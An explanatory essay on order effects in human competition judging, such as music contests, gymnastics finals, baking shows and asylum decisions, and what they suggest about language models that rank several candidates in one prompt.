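# What order effects in human competition judging predict about AI evaluators that rank a list of candidates

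## Judges who see candidates one after another

An order effect is any change in a candidate's score or rank caused by the order in which a judge sees the candidates. Psychologists and economists have looked for order effects in music competitions, song contests, figure skating, gymnastics and job interviews, where the same judges see people perform one after another. Large language models now score and rank candidates too, and their verdicts also shift with order. The question is how much we can learn about these models from the research on people.

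Twelve cellists played in the 2026 final of the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a contest for young classical musicians in Brussels, with two performing each evening from Monday 25 to Saturday 30 May, according to The Strad's *Twelve candidates will participate in the competition's final round* (2026). The competition draws lots to set the playing order and ranks only six of the twelve finalists, as its *The competition proceedings* explains. The jury rules in the Queen Elisabeth Competition's *piano 2025* (2025) require each juror to submit marks for all the candidates at the end of the round, without consulting the others. Under that rule, a juror would submit the mark for Monday's first cellist after hearing the other eleven.

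When an employer pastes twelve job applications into a single request and asks a language model which applicant should go forward, the process takes seconds or minutes instead of a week, but the applications are still in some order. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested a smaller version of this by giving four models sets of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The models picked the strongest résumé more often than any other, but they picked it most often when it came last and less often the closer it was to the top of the list.

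### How a language model processes a list

An AI judge is a language model asked to score, compare or rank candidates. Its prompt contains the instructions, the criteria and the candidates' material. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model revises over many layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds to a token's numbers a weighted mix of other tokens' numbers, with the most weight on the tokens that training has made most relevant. If a résumé has the line "led a team of nurses for six years", then by the last layer the numbers for "years" also carry information about how many years it was and what the applicant did in them.

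Most models of this kind use a causal mask, which sets to zero the weight that each token gives to every later token. The mask is there because the model is trained to predict the next token and must not have access to it beforehand. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, conclude that the order of a prompt's parts can change the quality of the answer. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) gives the example of a long prompt that ends with a question, where the model has to process the opening sentences without access to the question.

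When a prompt lists candidates A, B and C in that order, the model processes A's text with access only to the instructions above it, B's text with access to A's as well, and C's with access to both. The answer comes after all three, so its tokens can draw on the whole list. But the model computed the numbers they draw on for A without access to B or C. It is like a juror who takes notes during each performance, never changes them afterwards, and has all of them open when voting.

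Leviathan and colleagues also measured how much the restriction reduces accuracy. They gave seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row, so that the tokens of the second copy could draw on the entire first copy. When the models answered directly, doubling the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 pairings of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length was not the cause. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the advantage almost disappeared (5 gains, 1 loss, 22 ties). The researchers had expected this, since such reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. The tests were mostly multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so the results are little direct evidence about judging. But they suggest that an AI judge that writes out its reasons first is less limited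 by the mask than one that answers at once.

Order can affect a model through both the mask and the information about token positions that attention needs. Many models supply this information by encoding the distance between two tokens, so moving an application from second place to ninth puts it farther from the instructions at the top. Bito, Ren and He (2026) trace order effects to both sources in *One Pass, Any Order*, observing that the candidates form a set but the model processes them as a sequence.

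### One candidate, two candidates or a whole list

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judging, writes the task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates in the prompt and R is the result, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of one or more winners. The evaluation is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2 and listwise when n is larger. A sample pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model rate a single answer from 1 to 10. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4 when it scores them separately, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly.

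Pointwise evaluation cannot produce an order effect among candidates, because each prompt holds only one. Order inside the prompt can still matter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small model's verdicts changed when it judged a whole list of criteria at once instead of one per prompt, and the size of the change depended on the criterion's position in the list. A listwise evaluator is an AI judge that receives several candidates in one prompt and scores or ranks them together. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, Du and Liu (2026) give two reasons to prefer this to separate prompts, which repeat the same job description for every applicant, which costs money, and leave the model with no way to compare applicants. Listwise evaluation avoids both problems, but the order of the candidates can affect the results.

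A listwise evaluator either outputs a single ranking or choice after reading the whole list, or writes a verdict for each candidate in turn. In the second case, each verdict can depend on the earlier ones, because they are part of the text the evaluator is continuing. Li and Ding (2026) studied this second kind in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. Their judges received 30 research proposals in one prompt and accepted or rejected them one by one.

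*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) makes a similar distinction in human contests between end-of-sequence judging, where judges score everyone after the last candidate, and step-by-step judging, where they score each candidate immediately after seeing it. The parallel with the two kinds of listwise evaluator is useful but loose, because a skating judge marks the first skater without having seen the second, while Li and Ding's judges had all 30 proposals in the prompt when they wrote their first verdict. An AI evaluator would be closer to the skating judge if it received the proposals one at a time in a single conversation and had to judge each one before seeing the next.

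### Place and predecessor

Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, pointed out that "sequential order bias" had become a name for two different things. He calls a bias that runs through the whole event "overall order bias" and keeps "sequential order bias" for the influence of the performance immediately before. Plainer names are "position effect" and "predecessor effect". A position effect depends on the candidate's place in the sequence, regardless of who came before. Scores need not rise steadily with position. Psychologists call the effect primacy when going first helps and recency when going last does, as Rotthoff (2020) notes in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*. A predecessor effect depends on the candidate, or the verdict, that came just before. It is called contrast if a strong predecessor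 lowers the next score and assimilation if a strong predecessor raises it. Either effect can occur without the other, and in his 2015 data Rotthoff found rising scores with no sign of influence from the previous gymnast.

A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

**score = quality + effect of place + effect of predecessor + noise**

Quality here means the mark this judge would give if order had no effect. Whether that mark reflects real merit is a separate question, which Li and Ding call validity. They distinguish validity from measurement, which concerns whether a procedure recovers what the judge actually concluded. An order effect is a failure of measurement and can occur even when the judge's criteria are excellent.

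Noise is whatever would change if the same judge evaluated the same candidates again in the same order. It is a real problem with language models, so Roy and colleagues called each model 20 times per résumé. Averaging those calls reduces the noise, but it doesn't change the two order terms if the order stays the same. A larger jury doesn't remove them either, because every juror in Brussels hears the cellists in the same order.

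For accept-or-reject verdicts, Li and Ding apply a version of the formula to the log-odds of acceptance, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The formula adds the proposal's quality to terms for being first in the list, the previous verdict, and how strict the judge is in that batch. The same change in log-odds changes the chance of acceptance most for borderline proposals. A change of −0.5 lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to about 38%, but a 95% chance only to about 92%.

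An AI judge's preference for a label can also look like a preference for a position. Lists usually carry labels such as "A", and Du and Liu separate the two preferences. If the first applicant is always "A", the experimenter cannot tell them apart and has to shuffle the labels separately from the candidates.

### What order-independence requires

A permutation is one particular ordering of the same candidates. Bito and colleagues formally state the requirement that each candidate keep the same score in every permutation. There are six permutations to check for three candidates and 479,001,600 for twelve, but a jury hears the candidates in only one order.

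Suppose that candidates A, B and C have qualities of 8, 7 and 4, and that the judge adds nothing to the score of the candidate seen first, 0.6 to the second and 1.2 to the third, with no predecessor effect and no noise.

| Order of appearance | A's score | B's score | C's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.2 | A |
| A, C, B | 8.0 | 8.2 | 4.6 | B |
| B, A, C | 8.6 | 7.0 | 5.2 | A |
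| B, C, A | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 | A |
| C, A, B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 | A |
| C, B, A | 9.2 | 7.6 | 4.0 | A |

An order-independent judge would give scores of 8, 7 and 4 in every row. This judge picks the right winner in five of the six orders, so someone who checked only the winners could easily miss that order changes the scores in every row. The judge picks the wrong winner in the order A, C, B, which also shows why one order is never enough to diagnose the cause. B scores 1.2 above its quality there, either because it comes last or because it follows the weakest candidate. B's scores in two other rows show which explanation is right, since C, A, B keeps B last but changes the candidate before it, while C, B, A keeps C before B but moves B to second place.

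Researchers who study human contests cannot rerun them this way, so they rely on contests where the order was random. If organisers put the strongest performers last, scores will rise through the event, and strong performers will tend to follow other strong ones, even if the judges are perfectly fair. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2020) therefore used only finals where the order was drawn by lot, and then checked the draw. Across 180 finals, the average correlation between a gymnast's qualification rank and place in the running order was 0.00.

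An order-independent judge may reasonably give a candidate a lower mark because the field is strong, provided the mark falls by the same amount wherever the strong rivals appear in the sequence. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2021) separates the effect of the field from the effect of order in about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant, in which each evaluator saw about twelve candidates over two days. Better rivals lowered a candidate's assessment whether they came earlier or later, which is an effect of the field. The candidate immediately before had about three times the influence of the average other candidate, and the excess is a predecessor effect.

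### What would count as a successful prediction

The fact that people and language models both show order effects is weak evidence that the human effects predict the models' effects. The formula has two order terms, either can be positive or negative, and almost any judge will show some order effect if the experiment is large enough. The causal mask and the encoding of distance are reasons to expect order effects in a model even if no human juror had ever shown them.

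A prediction about position effects has to get both their direction and their size right. Roy and colleagues found that the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Du and Liu describe earlier experiments by Hou and colleagues in which a model recommending items from a list was more likely to choose a relevant item when it appeared early. Both results show a position effect, but a prediction that later places are better fits only the first. Size needs a common yardstick, such as the gap in quality between neighbouring candidates. The 1.2 points for third place in the table were enough to overturn a one-point gap between A and B, but would not have overturned a three-point gap.

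Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate's influence weakened when a break separated the two interviews, and grew when the two candidates were similar in gender, social background or field of study. If a similar process were at work in a language model, unrelated text between two applications should weaken the effect, and placing similar applicants next to each other should strengthen it. This is a harder test than matching the direction and size of the human effect. If the model roughly matched those but neither change happened, its resemblance to human judges would look accidental.

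The last test is how the effect responds to remedies. Bruine de Bruin considered whether judging at the end of a sequence burdens memory, in which case scoring each performance immediately should change the pattern. A language model still has the first application available when it writes its answer, so a remedy that works by reducing the load on memory may not help it. Drawing lots, as she points out, gives every candidate the same chance of a good place but doesn't remove the advantage of that place. That may be the best remedy available to a jury, since jurors can't hear the finalists again in a new order without remembering the first hearing, but an employer can send the same applications to the model in a different order, using a fresh prompt with no trace of the earlier run.

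## Does performing later earn a better mark?

In most contests that researchers have studied, people who performed later got better marks, though the advantage was usually small. Some careful studies found no advantage, and in two television contests the first contestant did best.

Researchers have reported a late advantage since at least 1977, when, according to Joustra and colleagues, Wilson found that synchronised swimmers who appeared later got higher scores. Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, mention an analysis by Manturzewska that found position effects in the 1960 Chopin piano competition. In by far the largest study, *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026) report that early performers in Japan's largest piano competition consistently got lower scores.

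### Why the order has to be random

Page and Page (2010), in *Last shall be first*, studied the televised singing contests of the Idol series. The singers who went last did best, and those in the middle, especially the earlier ones, were at a disadvantage. But as Asakawa and colleagues point out, producers have a reason to put popular performers first or last, to keep people watching. The late singers' success may therefore reflect talent rather than order. The Eurovision Song Contest has had this problem since 2013, when its producers began choosing the running order to make a better show.

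Drawing lots solves this problem over many contests because the differences in talent even out, but a single draw can easily be lopsided. In the women's vault final at the 2012 Olympics, the draw put the best qualifiers near the end. Joustra and colleagues calculated a correlation of −0.87 between qualifying rank and running order, where −1 would mean that the gymnasts performed in exact order from worst qualifier to best. If the marks rose during that final, talent alone could explain the rise.

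A draw also helps to separate position effects from predecessor effects, since every contestant after the first follows someone of the same average ability. It can't show whether a position effect comes from the judges or from the performers, who may really do better when they go later. Telling these apart requires other evidence.

### Twelve finalists in Brussels

At least three teams of economists have looked for order effects in the Queen Elisabeth Competition. Flôres and Ginsburgh used results from 1951 to 1993, according to *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*. Glejser and Heyndels (*Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions*, 2001) covered all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found strong evidence of bias in the ranking. Ginsburgh and van Ours (*Expert opinion and compensation*, 2003) used eleven consecutive piano competitions. According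 to the review by Asakawa and colleagues, all three teams found that finalists who played on the first day did worse, and that the first to play on any day did worse than the second.

The three teams used many of the same contests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Eleven competitions with twelve finalists each include only 132 pianists. The competition also keeps individual jurors' marks secret, so the economists couldn't tell whether most jurors were slightly harsh on the first day's pianists or a few were very harsh.

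Ginsburgh and van Ours used the order effect to test whether ranking high in Brussels helps a pianist's career, or whether high-ranked pianists have better careers only because they are better pianists. If two equally good pianists draw Monday and Saturday, the Saturday pianist will tend to get the higher rank. If Saturday pianists also tend to have better careers, talent can't be the reason, because the days were assigned by lot. Economists call the draw an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the suspected cause (the rank) and has no other connection with the outcome (the career).

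The two economists concluded that high scores do affect later success, as they put it in an earlier version of their paper, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* If they are right, a bad draw can leave a pianist with less work years later. Their conclusion depends on the draw affecting careers only through the jury's ranking. If pianists who go later really play better on the night, and concert promoters in the hall notice, the draw could affect careers even if the ranking had no influence.

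### What a later place is worth in a song contest

In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin found that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest tended to get higher ratings. The increases were similar whether judges scored each song immediately or waited until the end. Marks also rose steadily with running order in the World and European figure skating championships.

The clearest estimate of size comes from New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers. It lasts three days, and 10 to 15 judges hold up cards with their scores right after each song. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, collected 576 results from 2005 to 2016, all from contests where lots decided the order. To compare contests of different sizes, they converted each singer's place in the running order, and each singer's final rank, to a scale from 0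 to 100:

**converted value = 100 × (1 − (R − 1) / (n − 1))**

Here R is a singer's place in the running order or final rank, and n is the number of contestants, so the first singer gets 100 for running order and the winner gets 100 for rank. The slope linking the two was −0.186, so singers who performed early tended to rank worse.

Because the formula treats both numbers the same way, its slope means that singing one slot later improved a singer's expected rank by 0.186 of a place. The 576 results come from 36 days of competition, or 16 singers a day. In a field of 16, a singer can expect to finish about 2.8 places higher by going last than by going first. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 1.6 and 4 places.

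When Antipov and Pokryshevskaya removed the opening singers, the slope weakened only slightly, to −0.161, so the effect is not limited to the singer whom judges have nobody to compare with. It was also about as strong on the second and third days as on the first, although the judges had already heard the singers by then. The effect remained significant without the 2013 contest, where it was suspiciously strong. Even so, running order accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in rankings.

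The evidence from Eurovision was weaker. From 2009 to 2012, the running order was drawn by lot, and the organisers published the juries' rankings separately from the viewers'. Across 101 songs, the correlation between performing later and ranking better was 0.205 for viewers and 0.140 for juries. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya tested only for a late advantage and got p-values of 0.020 for viewers and 0.081 for juries. A two-sided test would double both p-values, so the jury result could easily be chance. The difference between viewers and juries could also be chance, so these data don't show that order affected the professional juries less.

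*How people vote in contests* reports a late advantage in Immortal Songs 2, a Korean television contest with a random order and many judges. But the first two singers compete with each other, the winner faces the third, and so on. The opening singer has to win every round to win the contest, while the last singer has to win only one. If there is any luck in the voting, the last singer has the best chance even when voters ignore the order.

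### How one lucky draw can count twice

In figure skating, the order of the first round can affect marks in the second. Bruine de Bruin confirmed the advantage of performing late in a 2006 follow-up with more data, according to Joustra and colleagues. International competitions have at least two rounds. The order is drawn by lot in the first, and skaters with better first-round scores go later in the second. Skaters who drew a late place in the first round got better marks in both rounds.

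Suppose two equally good skaters are drawn to start 3rd and 18th, and each later place in the starting order adds 0.02 points. The skater who starts 18th scores 0.30 points more in the first round. If that lead means the same skater starts ten places after the other in the second round, the gap grows by another 0.20 points, so the first draw alone has put them half a point apart.

Later skaters in the second round are better on average, so comparing them with earlier ones can't isolate the effect of position. The comparison has to be between skaters who drew late places in the first round and those who drew early ones. Skaters who drew late places also do better in the second round, but it is hard to tell why. Their later places in the second round may help them, or the judges may remember who did well in the first.

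### Mixed results in gymnastics

A gymnast gets a difficulty score for the elements in the routine and an execution score for how well they are performed. In the finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, usually five judges scored execution, each starting from 10 and taking off points for errors. The highest and lowest scores were dropped and the rest averaged.

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner found in 2006 that later performers at the 2004 Athens Olympics got higher scores, but they acknowledged that the running order wasn't random. Rotthoff's 2015 study used the qualifying round of the 2009 World Championships, which had four sessions a day. Gymnasts in the first session got lower marks, but after that it made no difference when they competed. In *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, he repeated the analysis with 1,239 routines from the 2013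 championships. Later gymnasts again seemed to do better, but the effect disappeared when he accounted for the routines' difficulty.

That disappearance raises doubt about whether the order was random. If starting place were unrelated to difficulty, controlling for difficulty should have changed the estimate little. The later gymnasts may have been attempting harder routines. Rotthoff describes the starting places as random, but Joustra and colleagues object that coaches could still choose which gymnast took which place in qualifying rounds. They add that some gymnasts don't try their hardest in these rounds because they are sure to qualify or are saving their energy for another apparatus.

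The estimates come from 862 men's and 572 women's routines in the finals of 18 gymnastics championships between 2009 and 2017. Each place later in the running order raised a woman's execution score by an average of 0.044 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), or between 0.01 and 0.03 points, depending on the apparatus and the rules in force. In the 2017 floor finals, the average gap between gold and bronze was 0.35 points, so performing three or four places later raised the score by about a tenth of that gap. For men, the estimate was 0.006 standard deviations per place, too small to distinguish from zero.

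Joustra and colleagues use the beam final at the 2012 Olympics to show why the order matters. Catalina Ponor of Romania and Aly Raisman of the United States tied for third place, and Raisman took the bronze medal because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman eighth and last. At the average rate for beam, going six places later was worth about 0.19 points, more than enough to decide a tie. But an average can't show whether the order affected this particular final, and Raisman may have earned her full score on merit.

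The difference between women and men could be due to chance. The gap between the two estimates is 0.038 standard deviations per place, with a standard error of about 0.023, and the men's data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.035 per place, which isn't far below the women's average. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that judges have more discretion in women's events. They can deduct up to one point on beam and two on floor for a lack of artistry, while men's routines have no such deductions.

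More recent evidence also points to little or no effect among men. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, examined men's finals at three Olympic Games and nine World Championships and found no significant link between starting order and either final ranking or medals. When they compared the first and second halves of the running order, only the pommel horse showed an effect, with higher execution scores and more medals for the second half. That result is weak evidence by itself because men compete on six apparatuses. Even if order never mattered, six separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

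### A late advantage or an early penalty

An upward trend in marks across the running order can mean that each place is better than the one before, or only that the first few places are bad. The Japanese piano competition has enough data to distinguish the two. Asakawa and colleagues analysed 1,850,992 observations from about 390,000 entries in its preliminary rounds from 2004 to 2022. A computer puts the pianists in random order, and they learn their places on the day. Five judges mark each pianist out of 10, in steps of 0.1, after the performance, but may change earlier marks. In the preliminary round, they know the pianists only by number.

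Compared with pianists who played eleventh or later, those who went first scored 0.117 standard deviations lower, those who went second 0.077 lower and those who went third 0.063 lower. The penalty kept shrinking for later performers and was no longer statistically significant from the ninth on. Going last brought no extra benefit, so in a long contest a pianist who plays 40th has no advantage over one who plays 15th.

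The penalty for playing first was 0.037 points out of 10, about the same as if two of the five judges had each taken off a tenth of a point. That matters only to pianists near the cut-off for the next round. But the penalty was larger in contests with nine or fewer pianists (0.236 standard deviations) and in the advanced classes (0.336), where many of the pianists hope to turn professional.

These results agree with those from Brussels, where the first day's finalists did worse, and with Rotthoff's finding that only the first session lost marks. *The first shall be last* also reports a disadvantage for the first contestant, in contests where the contestants judge one another. In the women's gymnastics finals, marks seem to rise steadily through the running order. When Joustra and colleagues allowed for a separate effect of going first or last, they found none, and the steady rise remained.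 But a gymnastics final has only eight places, and in the Japanese data marks rise over the first eight places and then level off. A short contest may show a steady rise because it ends before marks level off.

### Judges or performers

Later performers have information that earlier ones lack. In elite gymnastics the scores appear right after each routine, so the last finalist knows what mark will win. Singers can hear their rivals, which may make them try harder, and Antipov and Pokryshevskaya say that they can't separate this from an effect on the judges. Going first may also hurt the performance itself. Some of the Japanese piano judges blamed piano strings that had not warmed up yet, and Asakawa and colleagues mention that the first pianist may be more nervous.

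If gymnasts attempted harder routines in response to the score they had to beat, difficulty scores would change with place in the running order. Joustra and colleagues found no such change for women or men. This rules out a switch to harder routines, but gymnasts could still perform the same routine with more care or determination. Joustra and colleagues suggest that women may do better when they know the target, while for men the pressure may cancel out the benefit of knowing it.

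A better test is a contest where the work is finished before judging starts and nobody can react to the order. According to Asakawa and colleagues, two earlier studies found order effects in assessments of written material whose writers didn't know the order. So judges can produce an order effect on their own, but it is still unclear how much of the late advantage in live contests comes from them. Only the judges' share is relevant to an AI evaluator, because a job application doesn't change in response to the other applications.

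### Contests where going first helps

In one round of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest for amateur bakers, the judging order cannot affect how contestants perform. Everyone bakes the same dish from the same recipe and puts it in a randomly assigned spot on a table. The judges then taste the dishes from one end to the other, without knowing who made them, and rank them all. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish and that the last dish had no advantage.

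*Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025) uses data from 14 seasons of the British programme. In an episode with ten dishes, being tasted first improved a dish's rank by about one place and raised its chance of finishing in the top half by 14 to 15 percentage points. After the first dish, order made no difference. Reimão and colleagues found the same preference for the first dish in English-speaking versions of the programme from other countries. This is strong evidence that judges can favour the first candidate, although tasting may be a special case if the first mouthful is more enjoyable than the tenth.

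The other exception comes from a Japanese comedy programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. Ten acts drew numbered balls to decide the order, and 100 members of the public voted after each act on whether it deserved to be broadcast. They could approve as many acts as they liked, but only the top five went on air. According to *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions*, Arai and Okazawa found that going first raised an act's share of the vote by about 9.3% compared with the middle places, while going last raised it by about 3.1%. Acts that went first were also about 20% more likely to reach the top five. The comedians performed live, so they may have contributed to the effect themselves. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Is it advantageous to be first?* (2025) suggests that going first may help in contests where many contestants win.

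### How the effects compare

The effects can be compared roughly by converting them all to standard deviations. In a field of 16, final ranks have a standard deviation of about 4.6 places, so the 2.8-place effect in New Wave is about 0.6 standard deviations. With ten dishes, the standard deviation is about 2.9 places, so the one-place effect in the Bake Off is about 0.35 standard deviations. The gymnastics figure in the table is the effect per place multiplied by the seven places between first and eighth.

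| Contest | Data | Gain from going late instead of first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| New Wave | 576 results | about 0.6 |
| Japanese piano, advanced classes | 29,023 observations | 0.34 |
| Gymnastics finals, women | 572 routines | 0.31 |
| Japanese piano, all classes | 1,850,992 observations | 0.12 |
| Gymnastics finals, men | 862 routines | 0.04 (could be zero) |
| *Great British Bake Off* | 14 seasons | about −0.35 |

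A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average contestant from the middle of the field to ahead of about 62% of it. That can decide a close contest, but it won't make a weak performer win. The largest effect in the table is based on only 576 results. The Japanese estimate for all classes, 0.12, is the most precise because it is based on by far the most data, but it covers one competition with many children in it.

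Asakawa and colleagues' review of earlier work, which also covers tastings and legal decisions, cites eleven studies in which later candidates did better, two in which early candidates were at a disadvantage and two in which the first candidate did best. This count probably exaggerates the late advantage, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect and some of the eleven used non-random orders. The randomised contests still show a late advantage more often than an early one. It is reasonable to expect a small late advantage in a new contest, but the Bake Off and the comedy programme show that the effect can go the other way.

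## Does the previous contestant change the next mark?

In gymnastics finals with a random order, one gymnast's mark has no detectable effect on the next gymnast's. Outside sport, predecessor effects are easier to find, and they are usually contrast effects. Asylum judges, loan officers and interviewers are less likely to say yes just after saying yes to someone else. Professional essay markers do the opposite and mark higher after a run of high marks.

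### From Athens to the randomised finals

*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) suggested that judges compare each performance with the one before it, and that the second mark moves towards the first when they focus on similarities and away from it when they focus on differences. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts tended to get higher marks after a high-scoring gymnast. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) gives the correlation between neighbouring scores as 0.31, after controlling for place in the running order.

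Controlling for place in the running order was necessary because the order was related to the gymnasts' ability. But this control accounts only for a steady change in ability over the event, not for clusters of strong gymnasts in the middle.

The same kind of mistake can easily happen with Olympic diving scores. In *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, Kramer (2017) collected 3,872 scores from the synchronised diving finals of 2012 and 2016. When all the rounds of an event were pooled, consecutive scores were positively correlated in all eight events, as in Athens. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower marks for them, so high marks were next to high marks and low marks next to low ones. When Kramer analysed each round separately, none of the positive correlations remained.

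Gymnastics finals with a random order are a better test than the Athens data. Rotthoff had already found no predecessor effect, but in a qualifying round where the order may not have been random. Joustra and colleagues studied 1,254 routines from randomised finals. When the previous gymnast's execution score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.013 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028. The true effect is therefore probably between −0.07 and 0.04, well below the 0.31 found in Athens. They also found no effect when they analysed women and men separately.

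The Athens result most likely came from the running order, but this isn't certain because gymnastics changed its scoring system after 2004 and the later studies are not exact repeats. Damisch and colleagues also ran experiments in which they made two gymnasts seem more or less alike, for instance by giving them the same or different nationalities. Kramer reports that the second mark moved towards the first when the gymnasts seemed alike and away from it when they didn't. So an experiment can shift judges' marks in either direction, even if the Olympic scores don't show that this happens in real contests.

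The Idol series that Page and Page studied is less useful here, because a link between one singer's votes and the next singer's could come from the producers' choice of running order.

### How shuffling can imitate contrast

A random order breaks up the clusters that imitate assimilation, but it can also create a false appearance of contrast. Suppose that a judge has a fixed field of V candidates and would accept A of them in any order. Someone shuffles the candidates and records the verdicts. After an acceptance, any of the other V − 1 candidates may come next, and A − 1 of them are acceptable. After a rejection there are also V − 1 candidates left, but all A of the acceptable ones are still among them. Therefore:

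**acceptance rate after an acceptance = (A − 1) / (V − 1)**

**acceptance rate after a rejection = A / (V − 1)**

The first rate is lower than the second by exactly 1/(V − 1), even though the judge is unbiased. Similarly, drawing an ace from a pack of cards makes the next card slightly less likely to be an ace. The gap is the same however many candidates are acceptable, provided at least one is acceptable and at least one is not.

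| Candidates | Acceptable | Rate after an acceptance | Rate after a rejection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3/7 = 42.9% | 4/7 = 57.1% | 14.3 points |
| 8 | 2 | 1/7 = 14.3% | 2/7 = 28.6% | 14.3 points |
| 30 | 15 | 14/29 = 48.3% | 15/29 = 51.7% | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 6 | 5/29 = 17.2% | 6/29 = 20.7% | 3.4 points |

Marks on a scale have the same problem. If the marks are fixed and only the order changes, the correlation between one mark and the next averages −1/(V − 1), where V is the number of contestants. For a field of eight, that is −0.14.

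The acceptance rate falls after an acceptance only because the remaining candidates are slightly weaker on average, so controlling for each candidate's quality removes the gap. In this example, acceptable candidates are always accepted and unacceptable ones never are, whatever the previous verdict was. Any difference that remains between equally good candidates is a real predecessor effect. But the measure of quality has to be accurate. If it explains only half of the variation in the verdicts, about half of the false gap will remain.

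Another solution is to compare the previous candidate's influence with that of candidates farther away. Shuffling produces the same gap between any two places in the list, whereas a predecessor effect is strongest between neighbours.

The false gap appears when researchers repeatedly shuffle the same candidates, which is the natural way to test an AI judge. It doesn't appear when each new candidate comes from a very large pool, unless the researchers subtract each group's own average before comparing verdicts. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, warn that the same subtraction creates a negative correlation when an analysis gives each decision-maker a separate baseline.

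The gap also weakens Kramer's evidence for contrast in diving. Within rounds, the correlations between neighbouring scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.00 and averaged −0.21 across the eight events. Each round had eight pairs of divers, so perfectly fair judges would have produced an average of about −0.14. The organisers also drew the order once for each event and kept it for every round, so if a weak pair followed a strong one, it did so five or six times in front of the same eleven judges. The study therefore contains only eight independent draws. If each event counts as one result, the average is 0.07 below the average expected from fair judges, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance.

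### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

The studies outside sport are much larger. Chen and colleagues examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 United States immigration judges. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges take them in the order they were filed. Overall, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case.

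The effect is larger in some cases than on average. Many judges grant or refuse asylum to almost everyone from certain countries, so order can have little effect on those decisions. The researchers excluded them and kept only cases that followed another case of the same legal type on the same day (some people apply on their own initiative, others after the authorities have detained them). Among these cases, a refusal was 3.3 percentage points more likely after a grant than after another refusal.

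This is almost the same size as the false gap in a field of 30, but it can't have the same cause. New cases kept arriving, and the judges had about 420 each on average, so subtracting each judge's average would have created a false gap of only about a quarter of a point. The researchers avoided most of this problem by leaving the current decision out of their averages.

The effect was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality, and it was larger among judges with less than eight years' experience. Compared with their decisions after two refusals in a row, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants and 3.7 points less likely after a refusal followed by a grant. There was no clear difference after a grant followed by a refusal. This is evidence against judges keeping to a quota of their own, because a judge who was counting grants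 would respond to one grant in the last two cases the same way regardless of order.

Loan decisions are easier to check than asylum decisions because there is a record of whether borrowers repaid. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Indian loan officers judged old applications, six per session, in random order. Some officers earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower had repaid it. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one than after rejecting it. The drop was 23 points among those who approved between 30% and 70% of applications in their other sessions. When pay depended on being right, the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although a drop of about 5 points remained in that group.

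With only six applications per session, shuffling could create a false gap of up to 20 points if every session had the same mix of good and bad loans. But that gap would be no larger for officers on flat pay than for the others, so it can't explain why the effect depended on pay. The estimates also changed little when the researchers controlled for whether each loan was sound.

Baseball has the best measure of quality because instruments record exactly where each pitch goes. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone, or a ball if it missed. For pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone. It was just as strong when the previous call had been obvious and correct, so umpires were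 not just making up for a doubtful decision.

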